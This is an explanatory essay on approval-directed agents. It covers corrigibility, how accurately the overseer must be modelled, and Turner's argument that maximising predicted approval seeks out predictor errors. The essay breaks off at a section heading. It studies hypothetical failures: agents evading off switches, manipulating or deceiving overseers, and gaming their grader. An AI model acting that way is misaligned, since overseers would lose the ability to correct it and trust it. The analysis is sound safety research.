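# Approval-directed agents and how far they depend on predicting the overseer's approval

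## What an approval-directed agent is and what it has to predict

An approval-directed agent is an AI that chooses what to do by predicting how highly one person, its overseer, would rate each available action after thinking it over. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in 2014. In most work on AI safety at the time, researchers assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals and studied how to make those goals agreeable to people. Christiano wanted to know whether machines could do without goals. The proposal appears in *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI.

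Nobody knows how to specify what makes a whole future good, and an agent that pursues a slightly wrong specification may end up working against the people who built it. Judging whether a single action is acceptable seems like a smaller problem. But an approval-directed agent has to predict its overseer's judgment, so the safety of the design depends on how accurate that prediction has to be.

### The rule

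Christiano's examples have two characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, the agent. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Write V(a) for the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give action a on reflection. Arthur cannot be sure what V(a) is, so it works with an expectation E, the average of the ratings it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities:

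Arthur's choice = argmaxₐ E[V(a)]

where "argmaxₐ" means "the action a that makes the following quantity largest". A goal-directed agent has instead a utility function U, which puts a value on outcomes, and its rule is

choice = argmaxₐ E[U(outcome of a)].

The formulas look alike and often pick the same action, since Hugh will usually rate an action highly because he expects good results from it. They differ in who forecasts the results. The agent does so in the second formula, while in the first Hugh forecasts the results and Arthur predicts Hugh's rating.

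Chess illustrates a drawback of this approach. A goal-directed Arthur plays the moves most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves Hugh would judge good. The approval-directed Arthur will not play a sound sacrifice if Hugh cannot see its point even after long thought. He makes a move only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker player's judgment limits how well he plays.

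Hugh would want such a machine mostly because the rating is hypothetical. He can lie on a beach while many copies of Arthur work out what he would have said. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that the real one would have to make in seconds, and he can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate smaller steps than a chess move, such as each choice about which line of play to examine next, and billions of small approved choices may add up to much stronger chess than his own. Christiano expected the result to capture most of the benefits of goal-directed behaviour, to be easier to define, and to fail gracefully if the definition was slightly wrong.

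### Relatives of the design, and corrigibility

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners and narrow value learners under the name "act-based agents". He credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been one of the main critics of approval-directed agents. Arbital's page on act-based agents defines an imitation learner as an agent that takes the action its user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner as one that takes the action its user would prefer, given what the user is currently trying to do. An approval-directed agent has slightly more freedom than an imitation learner because it can take an action that would never have occurred to Hugh, provided Hugh would rate it highly after considering it.

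All members of the family serve the user's short-term preferences on reflection. "Short-term" preferences are about what the agent does next, or about what happens soon. They need not be whims, since Hugh may hold one for very long-term reasons, as when he wants money put aside this month for a pension thirty years off. "On reflection" means that what counts is the preference Hugh would have if he had good information and time to think. A chess player's long-term preference is to win. The short-term preference is for whichever move looks best at a glance, and the short-term preference on reflection is for the move that looks best after an hour's analysis.

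The boundary between act-based and goal-directed agents is not sharp, as Christiano admits. A person watching a chess machine may have a preference about the move (castling looks best), its consequences (the bishop should survive), the game, the reputation that a win would bring to a research team, and eventually about living a fulfilling life. Preferences can also be narrower than the move and concern single steps in the reasoning that produces it. Christiano does not claim to know where along this scale an act-based agent becomes an ordinary goal-directed one, or which of the many things that change along the way is the important one.

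The overseer's preferences about the agent itself matter most for safety. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, a June 2017 post, Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an agent that also keeps its overseer informed, helps him find out whether he built the right system, and leaves him in effective control. An agent with a goal of its own has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. When Hugh presses the button, Arthur turns off simply because Hugh prefers that it do so.

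Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* considers the harder case of an agent that has firm instructions to turn off but believes it could serve its users better by continuing to run. If the users would approve of shutting down, the agent shuts down, whatever its own opinion. Christiano allows that the users might make exceptions in extreme cases where the agent has good information. Hugh could therefore press the off button and Arthur, predicting that Hugh on reflection would have wanted it to keep running, would follow the rule and keep running. This is arguably what Hugh wants if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, Arthur has disobeyed a shutdown order because of a modelling error.

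Another approach builds corrigibility into the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally defines corrigibility and gives a method for making a goal corrigible. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block changes to its goal at no cost. That prediction also determines its reward when it accepts the changes, so it gains nothing by resisting. Christiano's agent doesn't need this modified reward, but its corrigibility depends on correctly predicting that Hugh wants to be able to correct it.

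### Four quantities that can come apart

"Hugh's approval" can refer to different things. Suppose Arthur is considering a queen sacrifice. Hugh would rate it 0.9 after an evening's analysis, and this is his approval on reflection, V. But Hugh looks at the position between two meetings and actually rates it 0.2. Arthur's overseer model, which has learned from a mixture of careful and hurried ratings, predicts 0.4. This prediction, V̂ ("V-hat"), stands in for E[V(a)] whenever Arthur has to choose. The outcome of the game is separate from all three values, and Arthur might go on to lose.

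The gaps between these numbers have different causes and remedies. The gap between 0.2 and 0.9 comes from Hugh's haste, and more time or better help would close it. His haste affects V̂ because the ratings he actually gives are the only ones anyone can record and train on. The gap between 0.4 and 0.9 is the error in the overseer model, and this error is why the accuracy of the prediction matters for safety. Neither gap explains the lost game. If Hugh was wrong about the sacrifice even on reflection, Arthur would still have played it with a perfect overseer model, where V̂ equals V for every action, because better predictions of Hugh's approval cannot correct Hugh's own mistakes.

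### Where the prediction comes from

A real Hugh could not do the rating himself. Steven Byrnes, who revisits the design in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), points out that a single person going about a day entertains several plans a second, and reckons that useful work from an advanced AI would involve billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also come in the terms of the machine's own world-model, which people cannot read. Something learned has to take Hugh's place, and Byrnes counts what happens when the substitute and the man diverge as one of the two main problems of the whole approach. (The other is that Hugh may simply not understand the plan.)

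Christiano considers several ways of getting the substitute, depending on what the underlying system can do. The easy case is a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The program asks the system what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good action a is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeats the question for every action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. Hugh can be replaced with a wiser overseer by rewording the question. A present-day language model will accept such a question as it stands, but it may not answer accurately.

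Hugh reflects for only a few hours by design. If he reflected for a thousand years, he might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation, which would make his ratings less useful. A few hours at a desk are close enough to ordinary life that his values should stay largely intact, and the ratings he would give afterward are also much easier to predict.

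A system at the other extreme can judge only perfectly precise statements, of the form "this algorithm returns this output on this input". Someone must then define both Hugh and his reflection mathematically. Christiano has written such definitions and is hesitant about them.

The remaining option, and the closest to ordinary machine learning, is to learn from labelled examples. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and of a quantity called approval, picks the action with the highest expected approval at each step, and updates the model whenever Hugh enters a rating. Hugh may enter ratings late, and may rate actions that Arthur never took. Christiano gives a small example from his own programming, a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods, A and B, for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use A" or "use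 B" and trained a model to predict his label. The program would then have used those predictions to decide whether to use A, use B or ask him for more labels. He felt less comfortable with this approach than with the others, however, and would not have used it where the stakes were high. Approval here means whatever rating is eventually entered, and someone other than Hugh might enter it.

To predict Hugh, Arthur has to choose which calculations to run, and if it makes these choices in order to predict well, it has a goal. Christiano's remedy is to apply the approval rule to these internal decisions too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Arbital gives each internal decision i its own approval function Vᵢ. The rule cannot cover every operation, since checking for approval itself requires moving data about, and at the lowest level the machine just executes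 its instructions. In 2014, Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent this way, with no goal-directed parts. The remedy also adds to the predictor's work, because Hugh's opinion of a step in a search procedure is a stranger thing to predict than his opinion of a chess move.

### Reviewing a small share of the actions

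Christiano then described a version that a programmer could write immediately, at least if high performance did not matter. The scheme in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* uses two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out without review. In the other 1% of cases, chosen at random, the proposal goes to B, which can accept or challenge it. If B accepts, the system carries out the action and B scores 0. If B challenges, the system calls in Hugh. He can use other approval-directed agents to look for faults in A's proposal, running them on a more cautious setting in which B sees every proposal. He then scores A's proposal and B's challenge, each as +1 or −1. The system discards the proposal and asks A for another.

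Hugh therefore sees almost nothing A does. Leaving unscored actions out of the labelled training data is supposed to keep A from taking advantage of this. A learns only from the actions Hugh scored, so it learns to choose the action that would score best if he reviewed it. The 99% chance that Hugh will never hear of an action gives A no reason to choose one he would reject.

If B assigns probability p to Hugh upholding a challenge, then B's expected score is p − (1 − p) for challenging and 0 for letting the proposal pass. So B does best to challenge only when p is above one half. Hugh sees at most one action in a hundred, selected by a second learned model of him.

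### How much Hugh has to know

Hugh's judgement can guide Arthur even if Hugh doesn't know the right answer, as Christiano's example of two boxes shows. One of the boxes contains a diamond. People could find out which with enough reflection, but to get an approval-directed agent to choose well, they only need to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the agent knows and how long it has to think.

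Suppose Arthur's evidence gives a 70% chance that box A is the correct one. If Hugh has the same evidence, he rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and Arthur, predicting this, takes A. If Hugh has looked inside the boxes, he will rate the correct one 1 and the other 0. Arthur does not know which is correct, so it expects ratings of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B on average, and again takes A. But suppose Hugh lacks a clue that Arthur has, and would rate A at only 0.4 and B at 0.6. Arthur, predicting this perfectly, takes B even though its own evidence favours A. In this example, Hugh has to know at least what Arthur knows, but knowing more does not improve Arthur's choice.

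This is a far lighter demand than judging whole futures, which might require more learning and wisdom than humanity yet has. It also means that people can actually do the reflection, with AI assistants, and train on the results. But the demand is not trivial. According to Arbital, the concrete scheme depends on the hope that AI systems will be nearly as good at explaining why they want to do something as they are at choosing what to do. Christiano gives the discouraging example of a drone, which is much easier to train to fly well than to explain to a person why a particular motor action suits the situation.

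Hugh's extra knowledge can also cause harm. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best unless the bridge is going to collapse, so its expected rating is 0.99, while the detour's is 0.01. Arthur therefore crosses, because these ratings give a 1% risk of disaster the same weight as a 1% risk of picking the wrong box.

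Arbital records two remedies, and Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate what was best given Arthur's information, and approve of crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or he can make the ratings reflect how much is at stake. For example, a safe crossing could score 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would have held. The expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, so Arthur now takes the detour. With these scores, Arthur crosses only when it estimates the chance of collapse to be below 0.5%.

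In the version that goes wrong, Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings correctly, and the fault lies in how Hugh rates the actions. In the version that goes right, the safe action's expected rating is only 0.005 higher, so Arthur would cross the bridge again if its model of Hugh overestimated the rating for crossing by 0.01. Small prediction errors can change Arthur's choice when a rare disaster and everyday inconvenience are rated on the same scale of 0 to 1. Hugh's other remedy tolerates much larger errors. If he rates crossing 0 and the detour 1 because Arthur could not know the bridge was safe, Arthur would cross only if it badly mispredicted those ratings.

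### Whose decision theory the agent follows

How Hugh computes his ratings also matters for decision theory. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Caspar Oesterheld (2019) asks what an approval-directed agent does where theories of rational choice disagree. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who is right 90% of the time has filled two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. It recommends taking only that box, for an expected $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Since the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, a causal decision theorist takes both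 and gets $1,000 more than the opaque box alone would give, whatever it holds.

An approval-directed agent can involve two decision theories, because the overseer uses one to judge how good an action was and the agent uses one to maximise its rating. Oesterheld proves that the agent's theory determines its behaviour if the overseer bases the rating on what it observes in the world, such as how much money the agent made. If the overseer sees only the choice and must infer the probable payoff from it, the overseer's theory determines the agent's behaviour, whichever theory the agent uses. Oesterheld expects real cases to mix these two extremes.

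Christiano's design belongs with the second extreme, since he considers it crucial that the overseer looks at the action and not at its consequences. This supports one of his original claims for approval-direction, that designers need not build a theory of rational choice into the machine and risk being stuck with a bad one. However, Oesterheld notes that ratings given before anyone looks at the results are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and they assume an overseer who knows everything the agent knows. The diamond example had the same condition, which becomes harder to meet as the agent becomes more capable.

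## The case that a rough prediction is enough

Christiano thinks that the agent, Arthur, does not need to know his overseer, Hugh, very well. Between 2014 and 2018, Christiano gave several reasons why Arthur should disappoint Hugh, but not endanger him, if his model of Hugh is poor. The reasons rest on different assumptions, so if one is wrong, the others can still hold.

### Half-hearted work

Suppose Hugh is apathetic and barely looks at the actions he rates. If he wrote down a goal just as carelessly, a goal-directed agent would pursue the flawed goal with all its ability and would have a reason to hide the flaw from him. Arthur has no goal to protect, and in Arbital's version of the story he just does lackadaisical work, which Hugh soon notices unless Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the problem. Christiano thinks the same is sometimes true when Hugh rates carefully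 but Arthur reasons wrongly about him. He expects straightforward misunderstandings to make Arthur inert rather than malicious.

The example of the apathetic Hugh is about bad ratings that Arthur predicts correctly, not bad predictions. To see the effect of bad predictions, suppose V̂ never differs from V by more than 0.05. At worst, Arthur underrates the best action by 0.05 and overrates another by 0.05, so the action it takes is at most 0.1 worse than the best one by Hugh's own standard. If Hugh would rate the best action 0.9, Arthur will take one he would rate at least 0.8.

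This guarantee requires the error to be small for every action Arthur might take, including strange ones that nobody has rated. A small average error is not enough, because the model could still rate one terrible action highly. Hugh also has to separate his ratings of harmful and dull actions by more than the 0.005 in the bridge example.

A bigger misunderstanding can do real damage. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 post about Christiano's research programme, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into his bank undetectably because it does not know that this is against his morals. Christiano replied that he would call the hack incompetent, not incorrigible. He did not think designers could prevent every such mistake, though he expected a competent agent to avoid this one. He would call the agent incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise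 correct it, or if it cut back its usual ways of inviting correction. He thought designers could more plausibly prevent these failures, because the agent has to go out of its way to commit them.

This reply weakens the original claim. Christiano now allows that Arthur may do harm through ignorance, and promises only that it will not resist when Hugh steps in. That promise is very useful if Hugh can undo the harm, but much less so if he can't.

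### Asking Hugh

Christiano's separate remedy for deep misunderstandings is for Hugh to approve of the action "consult Hugh". Arthur can then compare asking with acting as he compares any other options, by expected rating. Suppose Hugh would rate being consulted at 0.8, and Arthur thinks some plan has a 60% chance of a rating of 1 and a 40% chance of 0. The plan's expected rating is 0.6, so Arthur asks.

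But if Arthur misunderstands Hugh and is 95% sure he would love the plan, its expected rating is 0.95 and Arthur goes ahead. The remedy therefore works only if Arthur is well calibrated, meaning it is right about as often as it expects to be. A deep misunderstanding could leave it too confident.

Christiano partly anticipates this. He recommends that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him directly even if Arthur correctly knows what he wants, so that it will also ask when it only believes it knows. For example, Hugh could rate any action Arthur takes without consulting him in such situations at 0.5 or less. Arthur would then ask however sure it was of the plan. It would still have to recognise that the stakes were high and predict that Hugh wanted to be consulted, but it would no longer have to notice its own confusion. Hugh would have to be available and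 understand the question, which limits how long he can be away.

### Judgments that a crude model gets right

Much of Christiano's confidence comes from how obvious the most important judgments seem. According to Arbital's *Act based agents*, an agent needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano says much the same about lying to people and ignoring the off button. Even a weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

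Christiano argues that although manipulation looks harder to recognise, it is not hard to predict that Hugh would object if Arthur is considering an action precisely because it would mislead him. Yudkowsky has suggested that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano disagrees because he thinks judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively simple compared with inventing a plan that does.

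*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) gives examples where the line is less clear. In one, an ageing billionaire is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The valet can sway the will just by choosing which photographs go on top. In the comments, Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it is trying to change his mind about something, he can tell it to stop. To carry on, it would have to ignore him or lie, and then tell more lies to keep its answers consistent, with each step a more brazen violation than the last. Armstrong replied that an AI could mislead people with true statements, for example by saying that it was helping the billionaire write his will.

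Wei Dai, another participant, described an AI that has no wish to manipulate anyone. It openly offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and it presents the arguments so clearly that the user ends up with a mistaken belief. The user could question it at length and hear only honest answers. Christiano accepted that this could happen, and said he was not hoping for an AI that eliminates the possibility of moral error.

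A crude model is therefore enough for actions that are plainly bad once someone describes them, such as killing Hugh or disabling his off button. It may not be enough for choosing the order of the photographs. Christiano's argument holds only if the worst outcomes depend on plainly bad actions rather than on a long series of choices that each look harmless.

### Why smarter agents should predict better

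Christiano expects mistakes about the overseer to become less worrying as the agent becomes more capable, whereas engineers usually worry more about a mistaken goal in a more capable agent because it can do more damage. Predicting people is an ordinary prediction problem that AI researchers already work on, and a smarter agent should be better at it. An agent too weak to make these predictions would probably also be much worse than a human at acting in the world. He argues that if AI systems soon predict people well enough to be corrigible, their superintelligent successors should too. Researchers would also see plenty of evidence about this long before the stakes became extreme.

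Hugh can rate only a small number of actions, but Christiano doesn't think this would limit the predictor much. In *Learn policies or goals?*, he asks the reader to imagine trying to earn an alien's approval. A sensible approach is to watch the aliens, work out what they seem to want, and help them get it. Someone doing this needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, for example that the alien overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes it wants. Arthur could likewise learn most of what it needs from watching people, and use Hugh's ratings to check its conclusions.

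The trend holds only if Arthur's skill at predicting Hugh keeps up with the range of plans it can think of. A smarter Arthur will consider plans unlike anything Hugh has ever rated, and his approval of those is harder to predict. Arthur also has to use its extra intelligence to predict what Hugh would say on reflection, because a very good model of his hurried ratings would confidently predict that he dislikes the queen sacrifice.

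### Agents that infer what Hugh values

The main alternative is an agent that works out what Hugh wants in the long run and brings it about. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the extreme version, an agent that could keep pursuing Hugh's goals after his death, or rebuild the civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. Such an agent needs answers to questions on which people are unsure and inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. A narrow value learner arranging Hugh's appointment for Tuesday can keep asking him questions as circumstances change, and does not have to settle the cases where human intuitions conflict.

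Christiano objects to the ambitious version mainly because it tolerates so little error. If the agent's idea of Hugh's values differs slightly from what Hugh would conclude on reflection, the agent and Hugh want different futures, and the agent has a reason to stop Hugh from interfering. He makes the same complaint about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine starts out unsure what a person values and learns from the person's behaviour. Such a machine accepts shutdown because the order is evidence of what the person wants.

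*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can go wrong. In the basic version of its game, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward formula, so it mistakes the −50 for +54. This machine values the gamble at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The faulty machine loses 50 in 5% of all games, which makes the expected result negative whatever the human does.

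If the programmers force the faulty machine to obey an off switch, the human can achieve an expected result of 0.9. But the switch does not help when Carey gives the machine a way around it, because the machine generally uses it if it calculates that this will produce a gain.

A sign error throughout V̂ would be just as bad, since Arthur would do whatever Hugh liked least. Christiano's argument does not cover mistakes this large, but his design needs less to go right for the off switch to work. Arthur has to predict that Hugh wants it to stop and avoid badly overrating the alternatives, whereas Carey's machine has to value the outcomes correctly.

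Carey's error is large, but a slight one can also be disastrous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study machines that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step towards something else. Their example has three states, which can be pictured as a waiting room, a gate and a prize. Suppose the machine waits an average of 100 steps, loses 1 point at the gate, collects a prize worth 100 and returns to the waiting room. It gains 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. People like to see it at the gate, because the prize comes next. Suppose the machine wrongly learns from this that being at the gate is worth 5 in itself, rather than −1. By its learned values, staying at the gate yields 5 per step, while continuing to collect the prize yields only about 1.03. It therefore stays at the gate forever and actually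 gets −1 per step, the worst result possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens even when the confusion is very slight, provided the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. Their proof covers only this example, but they point to a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level.

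Hugh is supposed to think about the future when he rates an action, so he would rate "collect the prize" above "stay at the gate". An approval-directed Arthur compares the two predicted ratings and moves on, unless its prediction error is larger than the gap between them. The other machine gets stuck because it adds up slightly wrong rewards over a long future, which Arthur does not do.

Christiano allows Arthur to infer Hugh's values to help predict his approval, but Arthur treats the inferred values as an approximation and departs from them if it predicts that Hugh would object to the consequences. This protects Hugh only if Arthur has an independent way to predict his objections, because predictions based on the inferred values would repeat any errors in them.

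### A policy that nobody selected for hostility

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a more general argument in 2019 when comparing approval-direction with proposals based on uncertainty about human values. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) has to be quite specific to work against people, because it has to gather resources, resist correction and pursue other subgoals that would help with almost any aim. Turner argued that selecting a policy to maximise a signal reliably produces this behaviour, which is otherwise extremely unlikely. An approval-directed agent instead does what a predictor recommends at each step. Prediction errors make its behaviour worse, but they almost certainly won't form a coherent plan against its overseer.

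One reply was that approval-direction is also demanding, because someone must specify or teach the machine what it means for Hugh to consider an action "at length", and the machine needs a model of the present Hugh to start from. Turner answered that the important difference was how badly the agents fail when they get such things wrong, but described these opinions as lightly held. Turner has since called it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI's goals, and now thinks reward shapes the AI's internal workings during training. This view makes it less clear that training on a signal reliably produces an agent that pursues it, which weakens the contrast with approval-direction.

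The argument also requires Arthur's errors to be more or less haphazard. Arthur searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, which makes this assumption less reasonable than it would be if Arthur ignored predicted ratings when choosing actions.

### The limits Christiano sets

Christiano says in *Corrigibility* that his argument applies mostly on the training distribution, in situations like those the agent met in training. He sets aside whether the predictor is reliable elsewhere, and points out that any approach to corrigibility based on machine learning has this problem. He thinks the most plausible solution is adversarial training, in which engineers look for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. But he concedes that learned corrigibility cannot by itself protect against failures of reliability, because they can affect the corrigibility too. In the 2018 discussion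 with Armstrong, he added that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method that they believed would ensure it.

As in the chess example, the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how well the agent does. Christiano saw this as part of why the design is robust, but it also means that Hugh can't fall too far behind Arthur in intelligence. Hugh might take a few days to evaluate a decision that Arthur makes in seconds, and he can delegate the work to people he trusts. Christiano thought of human involvement as a solution only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote.

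Christiano's last caveat is that an agent might predict the approval of the wrong overseer. If Hugh makes a mistake in defining himself, Arthur could end up serving some other intelligent being. That being would have a reason to approve of actions that look good to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the mistake and fix it. Arthur would then deceive Hugh by correctly predicting the other being's approval. Christiano doubted that this would happen often, since a botched description of Hugh is unlikely to describe another mind of similar intelligence.

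Christiano was more worried about learning from examples, where an outsider might enter ratings in Hugh's place. Arthur might start serving the outsider as soon as it expected this to happen, and in the worst case that change in behaviour would let the outsider in. Or the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that imitates them in order to gain influence over Arthur. He called most of these possibilities obscure. But he later decided that the design could work with systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and that learning from examples was the version most like such systems.

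## The case that maximising predicted approval seeks out its errors

Turner later lost confidence that Arthur's errors would never add up to a plan against Hugh. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, his 2019 review of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that an approval-directed agent only does what a predictor recommends. By 2022 he was listing approval-directed agents among the designs that researchers should give up. He now argued that an agent that looks for the action with the highest predicted rating is also looking for actions that its predictor overrates.

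Under Christiano's rule, Arthur does not act to raise the ratings it will get later, as Turner pointed out in 2019, but it does make every decision by searching for the action with the largest V̂. An action can have a large V̂ because Hugh would approve of it or because the overseer model overestimates his approval, and the rule does not distinguish between the two.

### Caring about the rating

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school, and who can make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the choice makes no difference. But if he cares about her ratings, he chooses his plans by consulting his mental model of her, and as he gets cleverer he learns the model's quirks. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings, and the boy puts a little less effort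 into his work and spends more time near the gym. Eventually he discovers that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at the right angle, the model gives a rating of ten million instead of the 8 or 9 it used to give.

The boy has found an input that his model of his mother gets wrong, and he has no reason to avoid it, because he cares only about the model's output. He hasn't deceived his mother, who may never hear about the blackboard. A boy who cares about hard work can also be wrong about what counts as hard work, but he doesn't look for such mistakes, because a plan that only seems to involve hard work is no use to him.

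Turner is worried about agents whose whole purpose in searching is to get a high rating. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating, but is not searching for whatever would maximise it, so the objection does not apply to them. Turner was about 95% confident that researchers will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. In a follow-up, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls every approach that depends on robust grading doomed.

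Turner grants that approval-directed agents search over actions, and that there are far fewer actions than whole plans. If the agent has only a few options, he expects the problem to be mild. A chess position offers about thirty legal moves, and the overseer model is unlikely to be wildly wrong about any of them. But if an action can be a three-paragraph text, there are more possible actions than atoms in the universe, and Turner expects a smart agent to find some that exploit serious errors in the model.

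### What ordinary errors cost

Searching for a maximum turns even unbiased errors into overestimates. To calculate the effect, drop the scale from 0 to 1 and measure V in standard deviations from the average action. An average action is then worth 0, and about one action in six is worth more than 1. Suppose that V follows a normal distribution and that the overseer model adds an independent error e, also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5:

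V̂(a) = V(a) + e(a)

The variances of independent quantities add, so V̂ has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If Arthur considers 1,000 actions, the highest predicted rating will therefore be about 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.6.

Part of that 3.6 is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general formula for this situation. With both averages at 0, it says that the expected true value is the predicted value times V's share of the total variance:

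E[V | V̂] = V̂ × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)) = 0.8 × V̂

The chosen action is therefore actually worth about 2.9. With a perfect overseer model, Arthur would have found an action worth 3.24, so the errors reduce its gain by about a tenth. This loss is modest, and searching more actions still helps. The action with the highest predicted rating out of 10,000 has a predicted rating of 4.3 and is worth 3.4.

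This kind of disappointment is called the optimizer's curse. An agent that knew how noisy its predictions were could multiply each by 0.8 and expect 2.9 from the start. Christiano's rule arguably requires this, since it tells Arthur to maximise the expected rating, and the expected rating of an action with a raw score of 3.6 is 2.9. Here the correction doesn't change which action scores highest, because it shrinks every score by the same proportion. It could if Arthur knew less about some actions than others, because Arthur would then discount the scores of unfamiliar actions more heavily. But Arthur can only correct for errors whose size it knows, and as Turner points out, a wide enough search will also find the actions for which Arthur has misjudged the size of its errors.

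### One action in a million

Suppose one action in a million is a disaster with a true value of −100, but the overseer model rates it at 10, higher than any ordinary action is likely to score. Everything else stays the same. If Arthur comes across one of these disastrous actions, it will choose that action.

| Actions considered | Predicted rating of the best ordinary action | Its true value | Chance of meeting a disaster | Average true value of Arthur's choice |
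|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.01% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.1% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 9.5% | −6 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.9 | 4.7 | over 99.9% | −100 |

An Arthur that samples 100 actions encounters a disastrous one about once in 10,000 decisions, while an Arthur that searches ten million almost certainly encounters one in each decision. The overseer model is the same in every row. More searching improves Arthur's choices on average up to a few thousand candidates, then makes them worse.

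Ordinary testing would barely reveal the problem. The model's prediction for a disaster is off by 110, a squared error of 12,100, but disasters make up only one action in a million, so they add just 0.012 to a mean squared error of 0.25. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen actions would contain no disasters 99 times out of 100.

The example assumes that Arthur accepts the rating of 10 as accurate. If Arthur knew how the ratings of ordinary actions were distributed, it would expect fewer than one in a billion billion ordinary actions to reach 10, and it could treat such a rating as a warning. But it would also have to know that overrated disasters exist, and a disaster rated 4.5 would not stand out.

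The risk of disaster also depends on how many candidates Arthur evaluates over its working life. If it makes ten thousand decisions with 100 candidates each, it evaluates a million candidates, and the chance of at least one disaster rises to 63% unless Hugh corrects the model along the way.

### Where the candidates come from

The one-in-a-million rate applies to actions drawn at random, but a trained agent does not choose its candidates that way. In Christiano's concrete scheme, algorithm A learns to propose whatever would score best. If the scoring overrates some disasters, training can make them more common among the proposals. If training made them ten thousand times more common, one proposal in a hundred would be a disaster, and a sample of only 100 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

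Turner debated this at length with Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher. Shah pointed out that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something has to produce those plans. He also doubted that the boy who cares about hard work escapes the problem. His mother might accidentally teach him to value difficult challenges instead, and he would then enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah thought a grader could have flaws, as long as it was good enough that the agent couldn't exploit them.

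Turner replied that an agent's history shapes the plans that occur to it. An agent rewarded for high ratings learns tricks for getting them, and would readily think of studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds instead learns tricks for finding diamonds. It may stumble on a plan that fools it, but it has not learned to look for one. Shah agreed that the two histories would differ, but asked which rewards would produce the safer one, and why those rewards would not also instil something slightly wrong.

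Arthur's history depends largely on Hugh's reviews. Disasters that Hugh recognises become rarer among A's proposals, and those he overrates become more common. If he recognises nearly all disasters, training can reduce their rate to well below one in a million.

### Errors with heavy tails

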